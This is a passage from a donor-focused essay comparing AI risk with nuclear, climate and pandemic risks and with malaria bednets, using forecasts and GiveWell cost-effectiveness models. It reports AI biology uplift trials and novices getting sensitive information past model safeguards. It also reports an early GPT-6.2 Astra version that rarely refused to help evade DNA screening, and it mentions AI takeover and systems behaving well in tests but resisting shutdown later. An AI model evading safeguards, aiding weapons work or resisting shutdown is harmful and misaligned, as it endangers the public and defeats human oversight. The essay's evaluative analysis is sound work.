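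One of the six policies in the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear study was an assessment of the risks from AI. The median expert thought it would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. This suggests the experts think AI already contributes to a substantial part of nuclear risk, though some may have thought that governments able to agree on such an assessment would have better relations. Either way, a donor who funds this work reduces both AI risk and nuclear risk. More than half of the experts ranked the assessment among their top three policies for funding.

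### What would put nuclear war ahead of AI

The study also allows a rough comparison of costs. Its participants' favourite policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed country. The median expert thought that giving a non-profit $500 million to promote the network would raise its chance of happening from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying the 10-point increase by this reduction gives an expected cut in risk of 0.085 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed only 10 million people, that would save 8,500 lives in expectation, at about $59,000 per life. The superforecasters' figures give $625,000 per life.

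Those prices are far higher than the $4,000 for bednets, but they fall as the death toll rises. The next table shows how many people the average nuclear catastrophe would have to kill for the network to match the cost per life of other uses of the money. For AI work, it uses the earlier figures of $1,000 per life on the AI experts' forecast and $5,900 on the superforecasters'.

| To match | Experts' forecasts | Superforecasters' forecasts |
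|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 150 million deaths | 1.6 billion deaths |
| AI work | 590 million deaths | 1.1 billion deaths |

The explosions alone could kill 150 million people in a large war, but on Xia and colleagues' figures, the other three death tolls would require a famine. For a donor who counts only people alive today, whether nuclear war outranks AI therefore depends heavily on the dispute about soot. It also depends on the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, which is no better supported than the experts' guesses about the network. If spending on AI were a tenth as effective, the expert who expects a toll of 150 million would prefer to fund the network.

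For a longtermist, the importance of nuclear war depends on how often a nuclear catastrophe would lead to permanent collapse. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. If one in ten such nuclear catastrophes ended civilisation for good, the risk from nuclear war would be 0.4%, slightly larger than the risk from AI. On Ord's figures, nuclear war would be the smaller risk even if every full-scale war ended civilisation for good, because the risk would then be 5%, half his estimate for AI.

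### How much warming, and how many deaths

The physics of climate change is better understood, and warming has already begun. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* projects warming of about 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if governments carry out the policies they have announced, and nearly 3°C if they keep only those already in force.

These are central estimates, and actual warming could be higher. The main physical uncertainty is climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, has narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. If sensitivity were 4°C, the projected 2.5°C of warming would become about 3.3°C at most. The panel gives roughly a 5% chance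 that sensitivity is above 5°C, which could mean more than 4°C of warming without any increase in emissions.

Projected heat deaths rise much faster than temperature. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that heat would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, but about 9 million if warming stopped at 2.4°C. A 5% chance of 4.1°C instead of 2.4°C therefore adds about 4 million expected deaths. The estimate leaves out floods, crop failures, infectious disease and war. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat.

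Even 83 million deaths over several decades is about a tenth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. But if superforecasters are right that there is a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the expected death toll is 17 million, not much more than the central estimate for climate change. If AI experts are right that the chance is 12%, the expected toll is 96 million. Someone who shares the superforecasters' view and ignores later generations could reasonably consider AI and climate change similar in scale.

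Because climate change is much better funded, the harder test is how much good extra money would do. In Bressler's model, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes one extra death this century. To save a life as cheaply as bednets do, a donor would have to prevent emissions for 90 cents a tonne. To match AI work, the donor would have to do it for $1.33 a tonne using the superforecasters' forecast, or 23 cents using the AI experts'. If only heat deaths count, the real thresholds are probably lower, because the model assumes a 4.1°C path, where each tonne does more harm than it would with less warming. Counting other kinds of harm would raise the thresholds.

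### The argument over climate extinction

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of human extinction from climate change is very low. But Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that the worst cases are "dangerously underexplored".

One such case is the loss of the low clouds that cool the oceans. In a model that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, these clouds could break up at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, the world would already have warmed by more than 6°C by then. A world heading for 2.5°C would stay near 500 parts per million, so it would reach this threshold only if emissions rose far above current projections or if thawing permafrost and other feedbacks added a great deal of carbon.

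Kemp and colleagues put more weight on indirect routes. In a high-emissions scenario, about 2 billion people could live in extremely hot places, including parts of two nuclear-armed countries, by 2070. Hunger and migration might then make war or state collapse more likely. This is plausible but difficult to test. It also means that some of what people count as climate risk is nuclear or pandemic risk, and a donor worried about that route might do more good by working on those dangers directly.

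The two sides disagree less than it seems. A small risk can still deserve more research, and Kemp and colleagues give no probability of extinction that contradicts Ord's 1 in 1,000. On a longtermist view, climate change would match AI only if the chance of permanent collapse were far higher than 1 in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance of more than 4°C of warming, such warming would have to cause permanent collapse in 1 in 13 cases to equal the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI, and in 6 in 10 cases to equal the AI experts' 3%.

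Climate change can still come first for people who don't rank problems by their worst outcomes. Its harm is already happening, so someone worried about achieving nothing can be fairly confident that cutting emissions helps. The harm is also unjust, because the World Health Organization estimates that the most deaths will be in sub-Saharan Africa in 2030 and in South Asia by 2050, in countries whose people have mostly emitted little. If a government that has emitted a lot puts repairing harm it has caused ahead of preventing harm that may never happen, climate change outranks AI.

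### AI's electricity demand

AI also affects the climate. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world's total and roughly twice as much as they used in 2025. AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase.

The agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that emissions from powering data centres would grow from about 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI spread faster. On Bressler's figures, one year of emissions at 300 million tonnes would cause about 68,000 deaths by the end of the century. The report also estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is around 5% of emissions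 from energy, and more than four times the 300 million tonnes projected for data centres. But the agency saw no sign of such wide adoption, and warned that some savings could disappear, for instance if self-driving cars drew people away from public transport.

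## Outbreak records, AI tests and the comparison with engineered pandemics

AI and engineered pandemics are the two usual candidates for the largest extinction risk. Ord put engineered pandemics second, at a third of his figure for AI, and 80,000 Hours considers the two nearly tied. Pandemics rank this high mainly because disease spreads by itself. A single release of a contagious pathogen could in principle reach every country, while each nuclear weapon destroys one area. The attacker also might not need a state's resources. However, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk from engineered pandemics well below that from nuclear war.

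### What past outbreaks can and can't tell us

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of humanity, and Covid-19 killed about 0.25%.

None of these came close to ending the species, and humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If all natural causes combined had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably below 0.1% per century, although air travel and factory farms, which help diseases spread, are too recent to have affected most of that record.

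Laboratories have also caused outbreaks. A medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox in 1978, the year after the last natural case. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and many researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed 700,000 people. If those researchers are right, people have caused one epidemic in the past 81 years that killed more than 100,000, a rate of 1.2% a year. If Covid-19 also came from a laboratory, which experts still dispute, the rate is 2.5%. One or two events are a tiny sample, but they suggest that accidents deserve as much attention as terrorism.

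State biological weapons programmes have been large and secret. The Soviet Union's programme employed tens of thousands of people after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. No state is known to have started a pandemic with a weapon, perhaps because the disease would have reached its own people. Smaller groups have mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to kill people with biological weapons in the early 1990s.

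This record provides little evidence about engineered pathogens. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing people is a side effect, whereas an attacker could aim for both. The risk also depends on how many people are able to attack, which changes with technology. Suppose each person who could start a pandemic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any given year. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance of an attempt is 1% a year. If 100,000 people do, it is 63%. Decades without an attack are to be expected when only 1,000 people have the ability, and they provide almost no evidence about how soon 100,000 might have it.

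### Testing whether AI helps novices

AI could increase the number of people with the ability, and researchers have started to test this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants then spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that resembled parts of making a virus.

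Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without AI. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect therefore looks unlikely for those models and users.

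The effect was much bigger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

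The gap exists partly because laboratory work takes practice, which no chatbot can supply. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had also often given incorrect advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

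The research group GovAI notes in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen in the real world. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models without their usual safety filters, advantages that many attackers would lack. But they were beginners with eight weeks, and someone with a biology degree and a year to spare might gain more from AI. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

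The laboratory result surprised the people who study this risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without. These forecasters overestimated AI, unlike those in the 2022 tournament, who had underestimated it.

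After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast covers outbreaks, including accidental ones, that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They expected only slow progress, with 7% of the AI group succeeding if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

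### What the developers report

AI companies run their own tests before releasing a model, and since 2025 they have treated the danger as real. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials with novices contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level that year. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and turned on extra safeguards. OpenAI gave both of its GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

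Anthropic uses two thresholds to assess whether a model could help people make weapons. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had crossed only the first. The second threshold matters more for extinction risk because a new weapon could be worse than anything in the historical record.

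The next version, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of the second threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have met the threshold.

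Companies have an interest in finding that they can release their models, so outside tests are useful. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reported no step change in the model's biological ability in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But it also found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused.

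Some misuse may already be happening. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The physician Céline Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company blocked these users voluntarily, in the absence of legal safeguards. Strict blocking also stops harmless research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut biology blocks on that model by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology.

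### Forecasts before and after safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute published the largest survey on this question, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in July 2025. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
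|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against "jailbreaks", which trick a model into ignoring its rules, and a law requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove almost 90% of the extra risk from AI.

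Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the experts should have put the risk at 1.5%. Yet the similar group that Parry and colleagues surveyed later still put it at 0.3%. Apparently, people worry less about AI passing a test once it has happened and nothing bad has followed, or the test was a poor stand-in for what they feared. Either way, I would not rely much on the 1.5%.

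The baseline also looks low compared with the historical rate of 1.2% a year, if the 1977 influenza came from human error. None of these figures measures extinction risk, since even a tenth of humanity is about 8,000 times the 100,000 deaths they refer to.

### Why someone might put biosecurity first

It is easier to say what a defence has to do against a pandemic than against an AI takeover, because the way pandemics kill people is well understood, while experts still disagree about whether an AI system would try to take over at all. Clean indoor air and good protective equipment would help whether a pandemic came from nature, an accident, a terrorist or a hostile AI, and they would reduce ordinary flu in the meantime. These benefits should appeal to a donor who worries about achieving nothing.

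Developers can also test many of these products. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes from a room and how well a mask seals. A city can check whether its sewage monitoring detects an outbreak that doctors already know about, and a regulator can audit DNA suppliers. These tests have limits, because removing particles is not the same as preventing infections, and nobody can test a product against a pandemic that hasn't started. But AI safety researchers have no test as straightforward for whether a future system will stay under control.

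Some biosecurity measures work only against certain attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. Air filtration works after a release, whoever was responsible.

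The size of the risk needn't rule out biosecurity either. Adding the superforecasters' tournament medians for natural and engineered pathogens gives about a 1.8% chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 2.13% for AI. For someone who counts only people alive today, biosecurity would come first if a given sum removed about a fifth more of the pandemic risk, proportionally, than of the AI risk. That is a modest requirement, since the defences against pandemics are better understood.

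### Why someone might still put AI first

In the same forecasts, extinction from AI is about 32 times as likely as extinction from engineered pandemics, compared with three times as likely in Ord's estimates. To prioritise pandemics over AI, a longtermist would need to think that biosecurity spending is far more effective than AI safety spending, or that the superforecasters are badly wrong about pathogens.

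AI may also be harder to defend against than a virus. An AI system with its own aims might study a defence and look for a way around it, whereas a virus can mutate but can't plan. A defence that worked in testing could therefore fail in real use. This contrast is weaker for engineered pandemics, because human attackers can adapt too.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence with the right goals could reduce every other danger. This is a good reason to care how AI turns out, but a weaker one for giving the next dollar to AI safety, because pandemic defences also protect people from one of the main ways a hostile AI might kill them.

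### Counting the same pandemic under two causes

Comparing the totals for the two causes can mislead a donor, because a pandemic that AI helped to start is counted in both. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is 9%, divided as in the table below. The other columns show how many percentage points three projects of equal cost would each remove. All the numbers are invented.

| Source of catastrophe | Risk | AI alignment research | Safeguards on AI models | Air filtration |
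|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, without a pandemic | 4% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A pandemic that AI helped to start | 2% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Any other pandemic | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 9% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

AI leads by 6% to 3% if the middle row counts as AI risk, but pandemics lead by 5% to 4% if it counts as pandemic risk. Counting it under both makes the two figures add up to 11%, which is more than the total risk.

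The choice of label can also lead to the wrong grant. A donor who files AI-assisted pandemics under AI, and then judges air filtration only by the risk still listed under pandemics, will credit filtration with removing 0.3 points when it actually removes 0.5, and will fund alignment research instead. Donors can avoid this mistake by adding up the risk each project would prevent across every row.

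The overlap could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI enables half of non-experts, AI accounts for 0.95 of the 1.25 percentage points. With safeguards, it accounts for only 0.1 of 0.4 percentage points.

### Projects that serve both

Safeguards on AI models are the clearest example of a measure that reduces both AI risk and the risk of engineered pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers measures for developers, such as preventing jailbreaks, and measures for society at large. Another safeguard is to give verified users fuller access. Anthropic gives the general public a version of its top model with strong biology safeguards and lets biomedical organisations apply for a more permissive one, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside testing of models and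 screening of DNA orders also reduce both risks.

A project that serves two causes isn't necessarily the best one, as the safeguards in the invented example show. These projects also leave some risks unaddressed. The Forecasting Research Institute's safeguards scenario assumes that the most capable models stay proprietary, since anyone who can download a model can try to remove its protections. DNA screening would still help if those models could be downloaded, but it wouldn't protect against an AI system that seizes power without using a pathogen.

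The safeguards' value depends heavily on how deadly the epidemics they prevent would be. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts, the safeguards cut the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If the average epidemic killed 20 million people, as Covid-19 did, they would save an expected 170,000 lives a year and be at least as cost-effective as bednets at up to $680 million a year. If it killed only 100,000, they would have to cost less than $3.4 million a year to beat bednets.

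## Trial evidence in global health and indirect evidence in AI safety

The estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000 has much better evidence behind it than any of the equivalent estimates for AI work, but it still depends on a lot of judgement. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its calculations, so readers can see where it relied on judgement.

### From a trial to a price

Researchers have tested insecticide-treated nets in trials that gave them to some communities and not to others. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, combined five such trials covering 200,833 children and found that nets cut deaths from all causes by 17%.

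A donor needs to know what the next $1 million will do in a particular country. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates this for Uganda. It starts with a trial result that nets reduce malaria cases by 45% and assumes that malaria deaths fall similarly.

| Step | Estimate for Uganda | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delivering one net | $4.25 | The charity's cost projections |
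| Share of nets that people use | 63% | About 70% in the trials, minus a rough guess of 10% |
| People sleeping under each net | 1.8 | Household surveys, minus 6% for exaggeration |
| Share of them under five | 17% | Population data |
| Years of protection per net | 2 | Studies of how nets wear out |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria without a net, under five | 0.64% | A disease model, plus a guess about indirect deaths |
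| Reduction in that risk | 51% | Trials, adjusted for insecticide resistance |

Each net protects about 0.19 young children, so protecting one child costs about $22. With $1 million, the charity can protect about 45,000 children for two years and prevent about 290 deaths, at a cost of $3,400 per death prevented. GiveWell then reduces its estimate of the impact by 32% because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway, which raises the cost per death prevented to about $5,000.

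The estimate of how many people die from malaria is weaker than the trial evidence in this calculation. Few places with a lot of malaria keep reliable records of why people die, and GiveWell assumed that for every death attributed to malaria in the model, the disease contributes to another 0.75 deaths. GiveWell's middle range for the yearly risk of dying from malaria is 0.3% to 0.9%. Across that range, with nothing else changed, nets go from an estimated 8 to 21 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, which is GiveWell's benchmark.

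The comparison with cash also needs moral weights. GiveWell counts preventing the death of a child under five as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. About a third of the benefit in Uganda comes from higher incomes later in life. GiveWell bases that part on two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns and discounts their results by 70%.

Large programmes may also do worse than trials. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), on giving children preventive medicine in the months when malaria is common, mentions an observational study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the trials had. The evidence for mosquito nets is more reassuring. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) used household surveys from many countries and found that child deaths fell substantially as more families got nets.

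GiveWell did its own check before making its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Provinces hold net campaigns at different times, so its researchers compared households on either side of a provincial border, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that the campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. The protection also fades, since the surveys found that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign but only about half did two years later.

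GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented. It rates the grant as 16 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. One of the main concerns it raises is that such a large grant will lead other funders to cut back.

Older grants were less cost-effective. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the nets it funded in 2022–24 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved, compared with $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine. That makes nets only slightly cheaper than AI work, which would cost $5,900 per life based on the superforecasters' forecast.

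### Aid cuts and new money

In early 2025, the US government told many aid contractors to stop work and froze their payments. Only some programmes later resumed. GiveWell made 25 grants that year, worth about $53 million, to fill urgent gaps. When several countries were about to run out of malaria tests and drugs, GiveWell had to decide on some grants within a week instead of several months. *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* reports that GiveWell's staff think one of these grants helped prevent a national shortage of malaria drugs in Malawi, though they can't be sure what would have happened otherwise.

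A funding cut can make an extra donation much more valuable, but only if the funding isn't restored. In April 2025, GiveWell provided about $3.2 million so that six African countries could prepare their seasonal malaria campaigns during the US funding freeze. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* notes that US funding resumed in time in every country except Cameroon. Much of GiveWell's money was recoverable, which limited how much it could lose if the grant proved unnecessary. Gaps in HIV funding were harder to find because the US programme stopped publishing its quarterly data.

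By the end of 2025, GiveWell thought needs were greater than a year earlier and would keep growing. In February 2026, a US law recommitted $50 billion to foreign aid. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that the poorest countries are still likely to suffer most from the cuts.

Private funding, however, then increased. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced more than five times the $175 million promised seven months earlier, mainly because Coefficient Giving expects donors to have far more to give in future. GiveWell lowered the threshold for its grants from 8 times cash to 6. It tries to set the threshold where it can fund everything above it, so an extra dollar in effect pays for something near the threshold.

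If a grant 16 times as cost-effective as cash transfers prevents a death for $4,100, one that is 6 times as cost-effective prevents a death for about $11,000, assuming the same mix of benefits. The average health grant does better than that, but a donor's choice depends on the value of the next grant. On the superforecasters' forecast, AI work at $5,900 per life would then look almost twice as cost-effective as the next health grant. But Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its AI grants, so the next dollar for AI probably does less than the average one too.

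### Following an AI safety grant

A grant might pay outside experts to test whether new AI models would help someone make a biological weapon. To save lives, the grant would have to work through a chain of six causal steps.

| Link | What people have observed | What the donor must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays for extra tests | Testers do the work and publish reports | Nobody else would have paid |
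| The tests find a real weakness | SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade screening | The testers find the weaknesses that matter |
| The developer fixes it | OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time | It would not have done so anyway |
| The fix stops attackers | In one 2026 trial, about 90% of novices had little trouble getting sensitive information despite safeguards | Attackers can't get round the fix or use another model |
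| Fewer people make a weapon | A laboratory trial found no clear effect of AI on novices | AI would have made the difference |
| Fewer people die | Nothing | The weapon would have worked and spread |

The first three links are real achievements that a grantmaker can check. But versions with full safeguards had always refused, so SecureBio's finding may not have changed what the public could do with the model. The evidence on the next two links is discouraging, though it comes from beginners using outdated models.

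Policy work has a similar gap. A donor can see whether a campaign gets a meeting with ministers, whether a law passes and whether companies comply, but nobody can yet tell whether complying makes a catastrophe less likely. Loss of control poses a further problem because an AI system that behaves well in a test might behave differently once it can resist being shut down.

Researchers have counted deaths in trials of bed nets. GiveWell still has to guess at several steps between a grant and the deaths it prevents, but the trials show that distributing nets can save lives. Careful reasoning about the AI grant cannot provide that kind of evidence.

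### Why uncertain estimates should shrink

A donor could still put a number on every link in the AI grant and multiply them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, objected to treating such numbers like any others in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. A beer-rating website adjusts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

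Karnofsky thinks donors should treat a charity's estimate in the same way, by averaging it with what they would have expected before seeing it. The less reliable the estimate, the less weight it gets. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, then:

weight on the estimate = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

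The spread is how much projects really differ, and the error is how far off the estimate is likely to be. Since projects can differ enormously, it helps to measure both in factors of ten. Suppose a typical project scores 1 and the spread is one factor of ten, so about two-thirds of projects score between 0.1 and 10. Someone then claims that their project scores 10,000, which is four factors of ten above the typical project.

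If the claim's error is half an order of magnitude, its weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. Four orders of magnitude then shrink to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which reduces a factor of 10,000 to about 1,600.

If the error is three factors of ten, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. With that weight, four factors of ten shrink to 0.4, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

Nets are close to the first case, since GiveWell's range for the DRC grant implies an error of a little under half a factor of ten. The AI grant is closer to the second. If each of its six links were uncertain by one factor of ten, and the errors were independent, the total error would be the square root of six, or about 2.4, factors of ten. A claim of 10,000 would then shrink to about 3.7.

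These figures are medians, but a donor who maximises expected value should use the mean, which a small chance of an enormous success can raise far above the median. The means are about 2,700 and 27. The 27 is only about twice the mean for all projects in this example, which is 14.

By the AI experts' forecast, AI work saves lives at about a quarter of the price of nets, so if nets are 16 times as good as cash, AI work is about 64 times as good. Suppose a typical project is as good as cash, the spread among projects is one factor of ten, and the errors in the estimates are half a factor of ten for nets and three factors of ten for AI. Shrinking the estimates then gives medians of 9 for nets and 1.5 for AI, but means of about 16 for both. Half of AI's mean comes from a 1.4% chance that the work is more than about 180 times as good as cash. Nets are therefore the better choice for a donor who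 wants to be fairly sure of helping, while the two are nearly tied for a donor who cares only about expected value.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who do this should expect the option to do worse than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased, because it is often one that was overestimated by chance.

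*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. Half are well-tested and half are speculative. The two kinds are equally good on average, but estimates for the speculative projects have four times as much error. Using uncorrected estimates, the evaluator picked a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring speculative projects. After correcting each estimate with the formula above, the evaluator picked a well-tested project 90% of the time and did better than with either of the other approaches.

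The simulation assumes that speculative projects vary no more in their true value than well-tested ones. That may be wrong for AI, where success could be worth far more than any health programme. If the true spread is two factors of ten instead of one, the claim that shrank to 2.5 shrinks only to 17, and if it is three, to 100. The right spread is unknown because nobody has measured the true value of a large sample of projects.

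Karnofsky also argued that if a claim's error is as large as the claim itself, then beyond a certain point a bigger claim should count for less. If the prior has a spread of 1 on an ordinary scale, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. This would answer fanaticism, but only by assuming from the outset that enormous values are practically impossible.

The optimizer's curse affects GiveWell's estimates too. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the problem by adjusting its inputs sceptically. For deworming, where most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment, it multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. titotal is not fully convinced that this is enough, but found hardly any discussion of the curse among groups that rank more speculative causes.

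### Whether donors should ask for trials

People who fund AI work reasonably reply that nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing a global catastrophe, so a donor who insists on trials rules out the work without assessing it. Insisting on trials would also exclude most research and advocacy. In 2016, Karnofsky himself argued for "hits-based giving" at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an approach in which a few huge successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Neither funder had strong evidence in advance that the project would succeed.

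GiveWell largely accepts the point about trials. It says that only 29% of the money it directed in 2025 went to its four top charities, and that the rest included research and policy work. It has also begun to fund national health systems, which are very hard to test in a trial.

A list of famous successes doesn't show how often such bets succeed. If a success is worth 10,000 ordinary projects, a funder who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts does ten times as well as an ordinary donor, and one who succeeds once in 100,000 does a tenth as well. The Green Revolution and the pill are consistent with either success rate. They do show that some projects are vastly better than typical ones, which is a reason to assume a wider spread in project value and shrink estimates less toward the average.

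The results of AI safety work are also harder to confirm than these successes were. Farmers could see whether the new wheat grew better, and doctors could test the pill. If AI safety work succeeds, there will be no catastrophe, but people will still disagree about whether one would have happened without the work.

Coefficient Giving adds that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably have plenty of funding already, so a donor can add more by backing strange ones. That is often true, but bed nets are an exception. They have some of the best evidence in philanthropy, yet GiveWell estimates that without its grant, 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign in 2027–29.

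The best argument for favouring work with measured effects is that donors can find out when they are wrong. Karnofsky warned that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, charities have no reason to publish results that might lower it. The best argument for AI safety work is that there is no second chance after a catastrophe, so proof may come too late. A reasonable compromise is for donors to ask an AI project for evidence on every observable step between its work and a lower risk of catastrophe, and to reduce their estimate of its impact according to how many steps can't be observed.

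### Cluelessness

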